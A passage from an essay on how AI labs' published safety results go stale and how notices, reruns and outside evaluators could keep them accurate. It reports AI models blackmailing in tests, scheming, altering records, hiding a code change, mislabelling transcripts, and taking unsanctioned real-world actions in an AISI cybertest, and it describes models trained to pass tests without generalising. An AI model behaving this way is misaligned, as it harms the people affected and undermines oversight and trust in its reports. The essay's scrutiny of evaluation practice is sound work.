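Labs could also add a one-line notice, with a link to the newer results, to pages whose findings no longer describe their current models. In early November 2026, the page with Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study still had no notice of the newer results, six months after the company published them.

Most people who hear the story will never visit that page, but journalists looking for a source do, and so do chatbots that search the web. A note there would reach the people and systems most likely to repeat the figure. The lab also wouldn't have to withdraw anything, so the corrections dilemma, in which an outlet loses some trust by retracting a story, may be weaker here.

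Labs would also have to mark reassuring findings that have gone out of date. If Anthropic added notes to its page on blackmail but left its February risk rating unmarked, the notes would serve as advertising.

### Rerunning old tests

Labs have to rerun old tests on new models so that a note on an old finding has a new result to link to. This takes little work when the test already exists, and Anthropic has published the code for its 2025 experiments. Publishing the old and new figures together, as the company did in *Teaching Claude why*, lets readers see that the original finding was real and that the results have since changed.

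An old test becomes less informative as developers train against it. When Anthropic trained a model on scenarios much like those in a misalignment test, using examples in which the model had behaved well, the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the same examples so that the model also reasoned about its values and ethics lowered the rate to 3%. Anthropic then got the same improvement by training on very different examples, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. It preferred these examples because their effect is more likely to carry over to situations that no test covers.

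Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios like those in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from its training. Someone who saw only the blackmail scores would have thought Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 equally safe.

Labs therefore need new tests as well. In July 2026, researchers followed up the blackmail study with case studies of other failures on Anthropic's alignment blog, including agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Results like these also go out of date, and maintaining both old and new tests is expensive, especially for a smaller developer.

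### Outside checks

Some of the most useful information in these cases came out because outsiders were involved. Anthropic found its fourth security incident while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe, though Claude itself did the second stage of the review.

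The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published this result on 4 August. Anthropic's analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), appeared eleven weeks later, on 23 October, alongside an independent report. Until then, anyone could quote the result without Anthropic's account.

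Findings from outside evaluators also become outdated. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to examine an early version. Apollo found so much scheming that it advised against deploying that version. Anthropic attributed the scheming mostly to a tendency to follow harmful instructions, reduced that tendency, and released a revised model. But it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version and relied on its own similar scenarios. The claim "Outside experts advised against releasing Claude Opus 4" is therefore true only of a version the public never used, but without a retest nobody outside the company could confirm how much had changed.

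Labs can also test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025, and The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models. A company has little reason to invent a result that favors a competitor.

The cryptography findings are much harder to check, because the companies are keeping the details secret. The US government supported their account, but the companies had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, so it wasn't an independent source.

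### When an update buries bad news

A company that wanted people to forget an embarrassing result would also write "Our newer models no longer do this." The company chooses the test, decides when to publish, and can train the next model until it passes. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a lot of money at stake. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince investors that business was sound while assuring governments that their models were not too risky.

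The old result also still has some value. Anthropic concluded that its training had relied too much on ordinary chats and hadn't prepared models to act on their own. Any developer could make a similar mistake with the next kind of AI product. Readers who are told that the 96% figure is outdated might wrongly dismiss that lesson too.

A rough calculation shows how little such an announcement proves by itself. Suppose that a reader thinks it equally likely that a problem has gone or remains. A company would announce a fix 90% of the time if the problem had gone, and 45% of the time if it remained, because the new model had only learned to pass the test. After the announcement, the probability that the problem has gone is

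0.90 / (0.90 + 0.45) ≈ 67%

If a claimed fix is equally likely to be real or false, and an independent tester would confirm a real fix 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, the probability that a confirmed fix is real is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 90%. These inputs are invented, but whatever their values, a reader learns nothing from the company's own announcement if the company would make it whether or not the fix worked.

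Anthropic's record weakens the objection somewhat. The company repeated the 96% figure in its update, described training that failed, and acknowledged that aligning highly intelligent AI is an unsolved problem. It has also published updates that made it look worse, such as the fourth incident and the higher risk rating. But according to The Next Web, most coverage of August's risk report led with the rating. The Next Web considered another disclosure in the same report more serious, that Anthropic had run contractors' chats for eleven months without its filters against chemical and biological weapons. Readers who saw only the headlines would have missed it.

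A company's tone also depends on its audience. Anthropic warned in its filing to go public that its models could conceal misaligned behaviour and undermine oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such a filing, so it probably overstates the risks they expect, but it is still a useful check on more cheerful announcements.

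The Pew and CNN polls showed that most Americans are sceptical of AI companies, but they didn't cover whether people believe the test results that labs publish, and no other survey seems to have covered it either. Someone can distrust a company's motives and still accept its figures, particularly unflattering ones. If people believe a lab's bad news more readily than its good news, the 96% figure will keep circulating longer than the perfect scores that followed it, even though both came from the same company.
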